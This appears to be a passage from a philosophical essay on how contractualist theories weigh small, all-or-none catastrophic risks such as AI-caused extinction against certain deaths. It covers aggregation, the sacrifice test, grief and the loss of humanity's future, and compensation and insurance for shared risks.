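The worst-off inhabitant has practically no complaint, because dozens of people die whatever Arthur does. The people in exactly fifty places, from the 51st to the 100th worst off, have complaints of more than half strength, and the person in 75th place has a nearly full complaint. The complaints over all places total 50*h*, the same as when the risk is all-or-none, but in that case the total consists of a hundred million complaints of 0.0000005*h* each.

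The 75th worst off is therefore about as badly placed as any of the patients. If the treatment works 99% of the time, a patient's complaint is 0.99*h*, slightly weaker than that of the 75th worst off. Contractualists who compare complaints one at a time face a near tie, and need a reason to let numbers break it. Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator describe Scanlon's reason in Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*. Suppose you can save either one person or two others. If you ignore the second of the two, she can object that you are acting as though she weren't there. Contractualists who accept partial aggregation can add up the strong complaints about the AI risk, which outnumber the patients'.

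Ex ante contractualists choose the treatment in both versions, since no named inhabitant's risk has changed.

Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, draws a similar contrast but starts from the stricter view that the number of people an act helps never matters in itself. In one case, a thousand people are on a ship that may sink and drown them all, and you can lower the probability of this by 0.001. In the other, a thousand people have a disease, and you can lower each one's risk of death by 0.001, independently of the others. Both actions save one life on average, but the chance of saving anybody is 0.001 on the ship and over 0.6 with the disease. Moreno thinks that if the ex post perspective matters, this is a reason to help the people with the disease. She compares work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend,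 to helping the people on the ship.

### What Arthur can tell the patients

Funding the research would leave Arthur in an uncomfortable position. He would have to tell ten people that he let them die to spare everyone else a risk that each of them would hardly notice, and that would almost certainly not have killed anyone. He can't say that he saved fifty people instead, because he will save either a hundred million people or nobody.

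But it can't be a general rule that Arthur may appeal only to lives he expects to save. Suppose the research had a 40% chance of preventing a catastrophe that was otherwise certain. He would still think he would probably save nobody, yet he could justify his choice to the patients by citing the 40% chance of saving a hundred million people. Curran can accept this, because on her method each inhabitant would have a complaint of 0.4*h*, which is presumably relevant to a complaint against death. So the problem with Arthur's justification is that his chance of success is too low, and the cut-off for an adequate chance must be somewhere between five in ten million and 40%.

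It is hard to say where. Suppose the inhabitants live in towns, and each town faces a separate risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in it. Individual risks are the same as before, so the research saves fifty lives on average whatever the size of the towns. With ten people in each town, the chance that the research saves at least one town is about 99%. With a hundred people it is 39%, with a thousand about 5%, and with ten thousand about 0.5%. If the whole country is one town, the chance is 0.00005%. Arthur's justification gets weaker as the towns get bigger, but there doesn't seem to be a size at which it suddenly becomes disrespectful to offer it.

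Curran accepts that theories which rule out Arthur's research very plausibly also rule out many ordinary precautions against natural disasters, and that some readers will take this as evidence against the theories. In another of her cases, Late Train, stopping a train would save an unconscious man on the track but make a vast number of passengers late. She thinks a plausible moral theory should require us to save the man and at least permit us to work on catastrophic risks, but she suggests that there may be no theory that consistently does both.

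### The sacrifice test

Curran decides which complaints are relevant by using Alex Voorhoeve's idea that people are permitted to care more about their own lives than about a stranger's, but only up to a point. From this she derives the *sacrifice test*. A complaint against harm *x* is relevant to a complaint against harm *y* only if someone who could save another person from *y* by suffering *x* herself would be permitted to refuse. For example, you may refuse to become quadriplegic to save a stranger's life, but you may not refuse to miss fifteen minutes of football.

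Curran applies the test to risks with the case of Harry, who sees a child choking on a sweet across the road. Nobody else is there to help, and the child will probably die unless he crosses. Visibility is poor, so there is a very small chance that a car will kill him on the way. Most people would agree that he has to go. By the same reasoning, none of the inhabitants could refuse to save the ten patients just to avoid a five-in-ten-million chance of dying. Curran acknowledges that people might react differently to a more abstract case, such as having to enter a low-risk death lottery to save someone from choking, but she trusts their judgments about everyday risks more.

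The test gives a strange result when many people have to make the same small sacrifice. Suppose one child will die unless all hundred million inhabitants accept an additional, independent risk of death of five in ten million. If Harry has to cross the road, each of them has to accept this risk, and about fifty people would then die to save one. An ex post contractualist can avoid this result by applying the test to places in the ranking, because the person in 25th place would be nearly certain to die and could refuse. But if either everyone dies or no one does, the person in each place faces only the same tiny risk, so the ex post contractualist has to accept fifty expected deaths to save one child.

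Suppose instead that if Harry crosses the road, there is the same very small chance of an explosion that would kill him and everyone else in the country. His own risk is no greater than before, but it is much less obvious that he has to cross. Curran could reply that each of the other inhabitants would also have to accept this risk for the child's sake, so none of them can object. Anyone who still thinks Harry should hesitate is probably adding up the inhabitants' complaints, which the test was supposed to rule out.

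### Relevance before discounting

All these calculations discount complaints first and then check them for relevance. Curran considers an objection, which she credits to Kacper Kowalczyk, that ex post contractualists could reverse this order. As in Gas, Arthur could add up the full complaints of everyone who would die and then multiply the total by five in ten million. This gives 50*h*, so he should fund the research.

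Curran replies with the example of a new flight path over a remote island. It would make many journeys much faster but expose the island's only inhabitant to a tiny risk of being killed by a falling plane. Opening the route seems fine. But if Arthur's advisers judged relevance first, they would have to compare the travellers' convenience with the islander's death. Convenience is irrelevant next to a death, so they could never open the route, however small the risk. Curran concludes that judging relevance first would make ex post theories "unworkably risk averse".

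This reply works well against anyone who compares each complaint with the strongest one in any possible outcome, but less well against someone who judges relevance separately within each outcome. Planes almost never fall, and when none does, nothing competes with the travellers' convenience, so it counts. The route can go ahead if the total convenience is worth more than the small chance of a death. This method isn't excessively cautious, but it has the problem Steuwer found with the trapped miner, whose life many sore throats could outweigh because she might already be dead.

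### How Francis keeps small risks relevant

Francis reaches the opposite verdict to Curran about small shared risks, by way of a case about independent lives. A lottery will randomly select eight hundred of New York's eight million inhabitants. You can either save those eight hundred people from being killed or save Ted, a Californian who is otherwise certain to die. Francis thinks it would be wrong to save Ted. The argument then goes as follows:

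1. You should save the eight hundred, although each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 risk of death.
2. So a New Yorker's claim to protection must be relevant to Ted's.
3. Whether a person's claim is relevant can't depend on how many other people have claims like hers, or on whether you can satisfy them together.
4. So her claim remains relevant if all the New Yorkers' risks come from a single event that would kill everyone or no one.

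Applied to Catastrophic Risk, this makes the inhabitants' complaints relevant. They add up to fifty deaths, so Arthur should fund the research. Contractualists can resist this argument at two points. Steuwer rejects the first step when chance has yet to determine the victims, since he thinks statistical lives can count for less. An ex post contractualist can reject the third step because she thinks whoever is selected in the lottery has a strong complaint, but no one has such a complaint when one event decides everyone's fate.

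Francis still has to explain why the islander's tiny risk of death doesn't make the air travellers' claims irrelevant. He distinguishes three kinds of strength. A claim's *aggregative strength* is how much it adds to the total, its *relevance-retaining strength* is its ability to stay relevant against stronger claims, and its *irrelevance-making strength* is its ability to make weaker claims irrelevant. He suggests that aggregative and irrelevance-making strength depend on the expected loss, while relevance-retaining strength depends on how bad the harm would be if it happened.

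A complaint about a small risk of death therefore stays relevant even when someone else faces certain death, but it doesn't make minor complaints irrelevant. The islander's complaint leaves the travellers' convenience relevant, so the route can open. The inhabitants' complaints stay relevant when compared with those of the patients, so the research can go ahead. In Late Train, the man faces certain death, and his claim makes the passengers' delay irrelevant. Francis's proposal therefore seems to do both things that Curran suspected no theory could do together.

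Francis acknowledges that his view has a counterintuitive implication. Suppose we can prevent either the death of one Californian, who would be chosen at random, or a migraine for everyone in Texas. On his view, we should prevent the migraines if there are enough of them, because no single Californian's risk is large enough to make a migraine irrelevant. Francis tries to make this easier to accept by pointing out that manufacturing in-flight entertainment systems causes air pollution, which very plausibly kills at least one person. Few people think it is obvious that airlines should therefore do without screens. If the manufacturing were sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy, the case for stopping it would seem much stronger.

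Francis and Curran also disagree about respect. Francis sees nothing disrespectful in protecting New York in his case of the eight million New Yorkers and the hundred Texans. Arthur's chance of making a difference is two hundred times smaller, which may make people feel differently about his choice.

### A reduction of one percentage point

Complaints in Catastrophic Risk are weak both because the deaths would all happen together and because the research hardly changes their probability. To separate these effects, suppose the research lowered everyone's risk by a full percentage point, say from 2% to 1%. The table compares this with Arthur's original reduction, again giving complaints as fractions of *h*.

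| | Arthur's reduction, independent | Arthur's reduction, all-or-none | One percentage point, independent | One percentage point, all-or-none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 50 | 50 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of saving anyone | Almost 100% | 0.00005% | Almost 100% | 1% |
| Strongest complaint, ex ante | 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Strongest complaint, ex post | 0.995 | 0.0000005 | Almost 1 | 0.01 |

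Correlation does not affect the result for ex ante contractualists. The inhabitants' complaints are weak because the reduction in risk is small, and a larger reduction would strengthen them equally whether or not the deaths are independent.

For ex post contractualists who reject aggregation, the verdict depends almost entirely on whether the risks are correlated. If the risk is all-or-none, their view requires Arthur to treat the ten patients even after the reduction in risk grows to one percentage point. He would still have to treat them if the research cut the risk from 60% to 10%, saving fifty million people on average, because an inhabitant's complaint of 0.5*h* is weaker than a patient's. This verdict is hard to attribute to the improbability of the catastrophe, which has a 60% chance of happening without the research.

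With partial aggregation, the ex post result needs both features. At Arthur's reduction, the research wins if the deaths are independent and loses if they are not. At one percentage point, it wins in either case as long as a complaint of 0.01*h* is relevant to one of nearly *h*. It would lose if a complaint had to be at least a tenth as strong as the one it is weighed against, but the sacrifice test suggests a lower threshold. Many people would say that you may refuse to run a one-in-a-hundred risk of being killed to save a stranger, although perhaps not to save ten. If the complaints are relevant, they add up to the equivalent of a million deaths, which far outweighs the complaints of the ten patients.

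The strength of each inhabitant's complaint depends on the size of the reduction in risk, not the size of the original risk. Curran makes this point against the objection that real catastrophic risks may be much higher than one in a million. If Arthur's donation lowered the risk from 50% to 49.99995%, every inhabitant's complaint would be just as weak as before. But she allows that if people who face a large risk count as badly off, improving their prospects may deserve extra weight.

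This has an awkward consequence when many donors act. Suppose twenty thousand philanthropists are in Arthur's position, and each can lower the same all-or-none risk by another five in ten million. On Curran's argument, each must treat ten patients, which saves a total of 200,000 people. Pooling their money would instead lower the risk by one percentage point and save a million people on average. If complaints of 0.01*h* are relevant, the pooled fund should pay for the research, even though each donor acting alone should not. Steuwer found a similar absurdity with independent risks, where the right choice depended on whether a state or its counties decided. His version relies on dividing up the people at risk, so it doesn't arise for all-or-none risks, but dividing the risk reduction among donors still creates the problem here.

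### Malaria nets and extinction

The contractualist case for malaria charities also depends on how much they reduce each person's risk. The Rethink Priorities essay discusses the Against Malaria Foundation (the "AMF" in its title), which pays for bednets, and uses the ex ante view. In its main example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and two hundred other people each have a 1% chance. You can remove either her risk or all of theirs. Removing theirs saves two lives on average and removing hers saves half a life, but Fischer and the co-author think Amy probably has the stronger complaint.

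They argue that bednets lower some people's risk of death by much more than work on extinction risks lowers anyone's. According to the essay, people commonly assume that such work might lower the risk of extinction by one in 10,000. How much a donation lowers a particular child's risk is less clear, because the donor doesn't know which children will get nets. The authors accept that this reduction may be fairly small, but still expect it to be larger than the reduction from work on extinction risks.

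Suppose, for illustration, that one in every thousand children who receive a net would have died without it. Each net then lowers a child's risk of death by a tenth of a percentage point, ten times the assumed reduction in extinction risk. If work on AI could lower everyone's risk by a full percentage point, ex ante contractualists would have to prefer it to the nets. The authors concede that with a high enough risk and a large enough reduction, preventing extinction from AI "clearly beats global poverty work even given contractualism", but they doubt that most people's estimates are high enough. This disagreement is about probabilities, and it would be the same if AI threatened people one at a time.

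Moreno makes a comparable exception for extinction risks, arguing that people who reject aggregation can support work to reduce them if it is likely enough to succeed, even though everyone would be saved or lost together.

### How far an AI catastrophe would be all-or-none

Curran and Moreno both treat the AI risk as all-or-none, or nearly so. Moreno does so because extinction ends everyone's future at once, whichever danger causes it. Neither estimates how likely AI is to kill everyone rather than, say, a tenth of the population.

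Whether the catastrophe would kill everyone makes little difference to Arthur's choice. If it would kill only ten million of the hundred million inhabitants, and the research still saved fifty lives on average, the research would have to lower the catastrophe's probability by five in a million. The strongest ex post complaint would be ten times as strong as before, but still only 0.000005*h*. It would reach 0.01*h* only if the catastrophe would kill as few as 5,000 people. Curran's argument therefore works even if the risk isn't strictly all-or-none, as long as the deaths would come in very large groups.

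With larger reductions in risk, the difference could determine whether complaints count at all. Suppose the research lowers each person's risk by one percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the strongest ex post complaint is 0.01*h*. If it would kill one person in ten, the research must lower its probability by ten percentage points to achieve this, and the strongest complaint is 0.1*h*. A contractualist who requires complaints to be at least a tenth as strong as their competitors would then count ten million complaints that she would otherwise ignore.

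AI could also kill people in more than one way. Moreno considers the objection that some dangers, such as climate change, harm different people in different ways before extinction. She replies that longtermists can't rely on this objection, because what matters most to them is the vast number of people who would never exist. That reply doesn't apply to people alive today. If AI causes a series of separate accidents before any catastrophe, the victims' complaints are the ones that ex post contractualists take most seriously.

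This could change what Arthur should do. Suppose the research would also make medical software safer and so prevent about thirty separate deaths. An ex post contractualist who accepts partial aggregation could then fund it for that reason alone, because there would be roughly thirty strong complaints against ten. Protecting ten times as many people from the catastrophe wouldn't have the same effect, because on Curran's view a billion complaints of 0.0000005*h* each are still too weak to count against even one patient's.

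## Whether each person loses more when everyone dies

All the comparisons so far assume that death is equally bad for a person whether or not other people die too. Steuwer relies on this assumption in arguing against Tadros. If it is false, people who share an AI risk may have stronger complaints than their individual risks alone would give them. A person still can't complain about strangers' deaths as such, but those deaths might affect how well her own life goes overall.

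### Why we want other people to outlive us

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, uses the word "afterlife" for the survival of other people after one's own death. He asks how you would feel if you knew you would live a normal life span but an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Few people would say it didn't matter because they wouldn't be there to see it. You would be distressed, and Scheffler points out that your distress would be *about* the earth's destruction, so the destruction itself must matter to you as well as your feelings about it.

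Scheffler also thinks that many activities would seem less worthwhile. His main example is cancer research, which may take generations to succeed and is valuable mostly because a cure would help many people over a long time. Much political work and construction is similar, and so perhaps is art made for an audience. People happily do such work although they expect to die before it succeeds, but they might give it up if they learned that everyone else would die soon after them. Scheffler concludes that in some respects the survival of others matters more to us than our own.

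The asteroid would kill the people we love, which might explain the whole reaction. To separate their deaths from the end of humanity, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. Nobody has to die early, but the last generation grows old without successors. He finds it plausible that apathy and despair would spread, and that even reading or a good meal might lose some of its appeal. These people might only be disappointed, because they grew up expecting humanity to continue. But Scheffler doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would do any better. He thinks they might never have had much confidence in their activities.

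Suppose Ann is a cancer researcher. If she dies of a heart condition at forty, her colleagues can still use her results. If everyone dies, she loses the same years of life, and her work also fails because no one is left to use it. She can complain of both losses if the failure of her work is bad for *her*. Scheffler's argument doesn't quite show that it is, since something can matter to a person without being a loss to her. Someone may care about a rare frog and be no worse off when it dies out. If only experiences can make a life go better or worse, nothing that happens after Ann's death can harm her. But if the success of her projects is part of how well her life goes, the end of humanity can harm her even after she dies. A contractualist could also say that Ann has a personal reason to object even if her well-being isn't affected, just as people can have a personal reason to object to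 a racist rule that doesn't lower their well-being.

How much Ann loses depends on who is left, which correlation alone does not determine. In Gas, either all Californians die or none do, but people elsewhere would carry on with cancer research and remember the dead. Scheffler thinks people want their own communities and traditions to survive them, so the Californians would lose something extra. But most of his argument applies only if humanity ends.

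### Grief

Ann's daughter faces the same individual risk of death whether or not their risks are correlated. If the risks are separate, Ann may die and leave her daughter behind, but it is just as likely that her daughter will die and leave Ann. It is therefore a mistake to compare only Ann dying with her daughter and Ann dying and leaving her daughter behind, even though the first may seem obviously worse for Ann.

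Let *p* be each person's risk of death, and let *h* again be the strength of Ann's complaint against certain death. Let *g* be what it would cost her to lose her daughter and live on, and let *e* be everything that other people's deaths add to her own loss if they all die with her. If *p* is small enough to ignore the chance that separate risks kill them both, then:

Ann's complaint against separate risks = *p* × (*h* + *g*)

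Ann's complaint against an all-or-none risk = *p* × (*h* + *e*)

On the ex ante view, her own chance of dying is *p* in both cases, so correlation strengthens her complaint only if *e* is greater than *g*.

The daughter's death counts on both sides, but it seems to count for more in *g*, since Ann would have to live with it. Scheffler describes something like a principle of "loss minimization". We will lose our own lives in any case, so it is better for us if that one loss includes our separation from the people we love than if we also suffer each of their deaths. He offers this as a reason for wanting to die before them, but it applies equally to dying at the same moment, because an all-or-none catastrophe leaves nobody bereaved.

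Scheffler, however, thinks it is comforting to leave behind people who will remember us. Their survival makes the future seem more like "a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. Separate risks hardly threaten this comfort, because someone who knew Ann would almost certainly survive her. An all-or-none catastrophe would remove it completely and leave no one to use her research. So correlation adds to Ann's complaint when losing everyone is worse for her than the sum of losing each person separately.

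Suppose that outliving her daughter would be 0.4 times as bad for Ann as dying, and that *e* is 0.5*h*. Her complaint is then 1.4*ph* if the risks are separate and 1.5*ph* if everyone would die together. A second child would raise *g* to 0.8*h*, and her complaint against the separate risks to 1.8*ph*. But if Ann minds the catastrophe because nobody will outlive her, a second child adds nothing to *e*, and her complaint against the shared risk stays at 1.5*ph*. People with many close relationships may on balance have a weaker complaint against a shared risk than people who live mainly for their work.

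Another possible reason to think a shared death less bad is that it singles nobody out, but this reason seems weak. Someone who dies while everyone else carries on may feel unlucky in a way that victims of a universal catastrophe are not. But neither the heart condition nor the wheel involves disrespect for its victims, so it is hard to see what she could object to beyond the death itself.

Both *e* and *g* may include only what Ann herself loses from the other deaths. Her daughter has her own complaint against dying. If Ann's complaint also included her daughter's lost years, because Ann cares about them, the contractualist would add the daughter's complaint to Ann's.

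### Dread and despair

Some harms come before death. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, proposes a "no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis", on which human extinction may involve suffering that other disasters typically don't. People who know that everyone is about to die can't console each other that it isn't the end of the world, and they may feel a hopelessness that nobody can relieve. This suffering would be part of *e*, because it happens only if the catastrophe does. How much people suffered would depend on how the catastrophe unfolded. Torres also imagines an AI that kills everyone instantly and without warning, which would leave no time for this hopelessness.

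People suffer fear of a catastrophe now, even if the catastrophe never happens, so the formulas should not multiply that fear by *p*. For someone with fifty years left to live, a one-in-a-million risk of death takes away about 26 minutes of life on average. A single sleepless night spent worrying about that risk could easily be worse for her than the risk itself. Both ex ante and ex post contractualists can count the complaint about fear in full.

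But it would be odd to rely heavily on the complaint about fear. People fear cancer too, so the complaint is specific to shared risks only to the extent that they frighten people more. And if fear were the main problem, a government could solve it by keeping the danger secret, even though everyone would be just as likely to die. Loss of purpose is also unlikely to add much when the probability is low. In Scheffler's cases people know that humanity is about to end. Hardly anyone would abandon cancer research because of a one-in-a-million chance of that, though some might at one in ten.

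### Losses that nobody can complain of

*Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, by Mogensen, observes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The difference seems to be that if humanity goes extinct, no one will survive them. Many philosophers think this is what makes extinction so terrible, but it isn't clear that any particular person could object to it.

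Torres distinguishes *Going Extinct*, the process in which people die, from *Being Extinct*, the condition that follows. Some people think Being Extinct is bad in itself, for instance because nobody would ever complete a scientific theory of the universe, or because the universe might have lost its only moral agents. Contractualists can't use these reasons, so Torres counts contractualism among the *equivalence views*, on which extinction is wrong only to the extent that Going Extinct is.

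Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017) that people who already exist can object to what extinction would do to their interests, most obviously by killing them early. If a principle allowed extinction without harming any of them against their will, nobody could reasonably reject it. The billions who would never be born have no objection, she argues, because to wrong someone is to ignore her interests, and someone who never exists has no interests and bears no burden.

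Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, broadly accept what she says about existing people but reject the last step of her argument. They borrow Derek Parfit's view that a happy life can be *good for* the person who lives it without being *better for* that person than never existing. If we bring such a person into existence, they will be glad of it. Beard and Kaczmarek think this gives the person a reason to reject a principle under which they would never have existed, and that contractualism can treat failing to benefit people as it treats burdening them. They add that most of us would object to creating someone whose life would be miserable, so we already treat bringing someone into existence as morally relevant.

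One weakness of this comparison is that someone with a miserable life exists and can complain of it, whereas if humanity dies out, the people who would have been happy never exist to complain. Beard and Kaczmarek claim only to have shown that contractualists may take either position, not to have refuted Finneron-Burns. They also suggest that claims to be brought into existence could have lower priority than the claims of people who exist anyway. If Beard and Kaczmarek are right, there are more complaints against extinction, but the complaints of people now alive, such as Ann, are no stronger.

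The same event can involve a personal and an impersonal loss. If humanity ended, there would be no more music. A composer can't object to that on behalf of music, but she can object that nobody will hear the symphony she spent ten years on. Frick looks beyond individual complaints and argues that humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo argues against basing our reasons to prevent extinction on this kind of value. Even if Frick is right, final value can't be part of *e*, because its loss isn't a loss to any one person.

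A proposal about past sacrifices comes closer to giving existing people an extra complaint. In Kaczmarek and Beard's *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, a stranger, Michael, gives Jeff part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks himself to death within four months. Kaczmarek and Beard think Jeff has wronged Michael by wasting his sacrifice. They argue that we would similarly wrong people who gave up a great deal for the future if we let humanity die out. Finneron-Burns (2021) replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* that their argument depends on an unsupported assumption about the benefits of being brought into existence. According to Kaczmarek and Beard, she also denies that people can betray a trust they never agreed to. They answer that Michael only had to expect Jeff to respond to moral reasons.

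Their argument keeps the complaint personal, since it belongs to whoever made the sacrifice. But the size of the sacrifice limits how much the argument can add to the complaint. If Michael has fifty years left and extinction made his ten lost years a complete waste, this would add about 0.2*h* to his complaint.

### How large the extra loss would have to be

On the ex post view, everyone's place in the ranking has the same complaint against an all-or-none risk, now *p* × (*h* + *e*), if *e* is the same for everyone. To be as strong as one person's complaint against certain death, it has to equal *h*, which means that:

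*e* = (1/*p* − 1) × *h*

The table gives the result for two probabilities. One in ten is roughly the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, quoted by Torres, of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a century, though Ord's category includes more than extinction. The leg is again worth a fifth of a life, and all figures are multiples of *h*.

| To be as strong as | *e* needed if *p* is one in a million | *e* needed if *p* is one in ten |
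|---|---|---|
| A certain death | 999,999 | 9 |
| The certain loss of a leg | 199,999 | 1 |
| A tenth of a complaint against certain death | 99,999 | 0 |

For someone with fifty years left to live, 999,999 times *h* equals the loss of about fifty million years of life. No failed project or lost memory could be that bad for one person. In Arthur's case, the research lowers the risk by only five in ten million, so an inhabitant's complaint would match a patient's only if the extra loss were about two million times as bad as death.

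Nine times *h* is less absurd, and Scheffler says that in some respects the survival of others matters more to us than our own. We can test this number by asking whether Ann would accept certain death to remove a 10% chance that everyone, including her, will die. If she thinks the two are equally bad, then 0.1 × (*h* + *e*) = *h*, so *e* is nine times *h*. Many parents might agree to die, but mostly for their children's sake, and the children's deaths already count in the children's own complaints. Ann would have to find the exchange worthwhile for her own sake, and it is hard to believe that many people would.

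A smaller extra loss could still matter to contractualists who accept partial aggregation. If a complaint is again relevant only when it is at least a tenth as strong as the competing complaint, an all-or-none risk normally has to reach 10% before it counts against a certain death. If the end of humanity added a loss for each person as bad as her own death, each complaint would be twice as strong and the threshold would fall to 5%. A 5% risk of extinction, which would otherwise be irrelevant, would then outweigh any realistic number of certain deaths.

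## Imposing a shared risk: benefits, consent and compensation

The philanthropist Arthur only declines to reduce a danger that somebody else created. People who build risky technology create the danger, and those they expose to it seem to have more to object to than the people Arthur leaves unprotected. As with the racist rule, a person can object to how she is treated as well as to how much she loses. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) describes a rule that lets you aim a six-chambered gun loaded with five rounds at a stranger's legs, pull the trigger once, and pay for any damage. The rule is wrong even if the payment would fully make up for the injury.

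Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and Risk Imposition*, thinks contractualism is in some ways well placed to explain why we may reasonably accept a risk of harms that nobody could permissibly inflict on us directly. But "directly" is hard to define here, especially for those who, like Scanlon in his later work, doubt that an agent's intentions affect whether an act is permissible. Careful drivers and AI developers don't aim to harm anyone. If they may expose other people to danger, it has to be because those people benefit, consent or receive compensation.

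### Shared benefits and separate groups

Ambulances ignore red lights, which makes fatal collisions more likely for everyone. James argues in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* that we accept this because each of us may one day need to get to hospital quickly. The people who bear the risk also get the protection, and each person's prospects improve. Driving and flying are similar for people who do them.

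A general benefit isn't always enough to justify a risk. Dangerous work may improve every worker's prospects, but James thinks workers may still be entitled to better safety standards if these are reasonably affordable. Cai (2021), in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, similarly holds that people can reject a risk whenever "a similar benefit could be achieved with a lower level of risk" (quoted in Endörfer).

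A risk is harder to justify when one group benefits and another is exposed to it. In a case Endörfer takes from the philosopher Rahul Kumar, Jeb is an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a busy flight path. Ten million people are in his position, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury from falling debris over a lifetime. One day a piece of debris severs Jeb's left arm.

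As with driving, ex ante contractualists permit the flights. Ex post contractualists seem to have to ban them, because about ten people will be injured and the chance that nobody will be is less than one in 20,000.

### What the airlines owe Jeb

Cai argues that society must compensate the victims of the risks it imposes, and that everyone who benefits from a risk should share the cost. She sees this as a case for social insurance. Endörfer agrees that Jeb should be compensated but argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain why.

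Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the loss of an arm. The airlines could pay each victim that amount, or they could pay everyone under the flight paths fifty cents in advance and nothing later. Before the accident, both schemes have an expected value of fifty cents to Jeb. An advance payment of a dollar would be worth more to him than the first scheme, so on the ex ante view he couldn't reject it. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell a man who has lost his arm that the dollar he received was his compensation.

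One might reply that people are risk-averse and would rather be insured. Endörfer answers that they would still prefer a large enough advance payment, perhaps $10,000. That would cost $100 billion instead of about $5 million, but contractualists don't add up costs across people, and each contributor's share might be small. Cai suggests that guaranteed compensation relieves fear, and Endörfer similarly answers that the airlines could slightly increase the advance payment to compensate for the fear.

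A better reply is that Jeb's injury creates a new choice. James notes that when a court considers compensation for harm already done, ex ante contractualists ask what efforts people could reasonably expect from then on. At that point Jeb stands to lose $500,000 worth of help, and each contributor very little. Endörfer considers a duty to aid the injured, and objects that if it were generous enough to replace compensation, ex post contractualists could also appeal to it and permit the flights, so the ex ante view would no longer have the advantage of being less restrictive. That seems right, but it doesn't show that ex ante contractualists would have to leave Jeb without help.

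### When everyone needs the money at once

What follows extends Endörfer's argument to risks that would harm everyone together, which he doesn't discuss. Suppose the airlines set aside a dollar for each of the ten million people under the flight paths. If the accidents are independent, this fund will almost certainly cover them all. Now suppose instead that either all ten million people will lose an arm in a single event or nobody will be harmed.

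| | Independent accidents | All-or-none event |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Average cost of full compensation | $5 million | $5 million |
| Chance that $10 million covers every claim | 99.8% | 99.9999% |
| Cost if the all-or-none event happens | – | $5 trillion |
| Payment to each victim if it happens | – | $1 |

The fund is slightly more likely to be adequate in the all-or-none case, but only because it will probably never have to pay anything. If the event happens, the fund will be far too small. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) puts the spare capital of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion. Even if they paid out all of it, each victim would get $110,000.

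In this example, the victims are still alive and people elsewhere could help them. If an all-or-none risk kills the whole of humanity, there is no one to pay and no one to receive the money. It may seem that everyone therefore has a stronger complaint against the risk. Let *a* be the strength of a complaint against certainly losing an arm, *p* a person's chance of losing it, and *c* the share of the loss that compensation would make good. On the ex ante view:

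complaint = *p* × *a* × (1 − *c*)

Full compensation reduces the complaint to zero. If nobody can pay, the complaint returns to *p* × *a*. By preventing compensation, the correlation makes the complaint stronger than it would be against an insured risk, but only as strong as it would be against any other uninsured risk of the same size.

For deaths, it removes even less. Endörfer counts death as a harm that nobody can compensate, so *c* is close to zero for the person who dies, whether she dies alone or with everyone else. Payments after a fatal accident mostly help the victim's family, and extinction leaves no family to complain about not being paid.

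Ex ante contractualists can answer the callousness objection when a risk will kill either everyone or no one. It would be callous to refuse Jeb help that others could easily give him, but after an extinction there is no one left to help or be helped, so people can only be paid beforehand. Ferretti's *The Injustice of Risk Imposition and ex ante Compensation* gives a qualified defence of paying everyone exposed to a risk, partly because it may have practical advantages.

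But compensation soon becomes unaffordable as the risk grows. Suppose people would accept ten dollars to run a one-in-a-million risk of death. Paying eight billion people to run that risk would cost $80 billion, which a rich industry might manage. At the same rate, a 1% risk would cost $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year.

### Must the risk be compensable?

One could instead make compensation a condition of imposing the risk at all. Endörfer quotes Cai as requiring a "guarantee that victims of risk materialization will be compensated" so as to reasonably reduce their harm. Nobody can guarantee compensation for extinction, or for a pedestrian who dies instantly. A strict reading would therefore prohibit driving as well as any activity with the slightest chance of causing extinction. To permit driving, the principle must require only whatever compensation is possible,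 and then it doesn't rule out the extinction risk.

Endörfer also thinks that ex post contractualists will tend to favor prohibition when compensation would be extremely expensive, perhaps because very many people would be harmed. The people who would have to pay then have a weighty objection too. This argument fits the $5 trillion case better than extinction, after which nobody would have to pay. But even in the $5 trillion case, a contractualist who discounts the victims' burdens presumably has to discount the payers' burdens as well.

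Endörfer's treatment of deaths is more lenient towards shared risks than he may have intended. He says that ex post contractualists should prohibit an activity that will foreseeably kill someone for the sake of lesser benefits. He defines a harm as foreseeable if each of *n* people has roughly a one-in-*n* chance of suffering it or, "put another way", if the chance that at least one of them suffers it is near one. These conditions are not equivalent, since Gas meets the first but not the second, because almost certainly nobody will die. If the second condition is what matters, as his later discussion suggests, an airline whose debris will kill ten people needs a much stronger justification than a company that will probably kill nobody but might kill everyone.

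A lack of compensation could indirectly strengthen the complaint. The prospect of paying damages gives people a reason to be careful. A company that knows no one could sue it after a catastrophe may take fewer precautions, which raises *p* for everybody. This is a reason to care about liability even when the victims would never receive the money.

### Insurance against AI catastrophes

Insurers already have trouble with much smaller correlated losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) considers a case in which many insured businesses depend on the same AI model. If the model fails, they all have claims at once, and none of them would pay a premium high enough to cover the maximum loss. Allen (2026) reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers are pulling back from AI.

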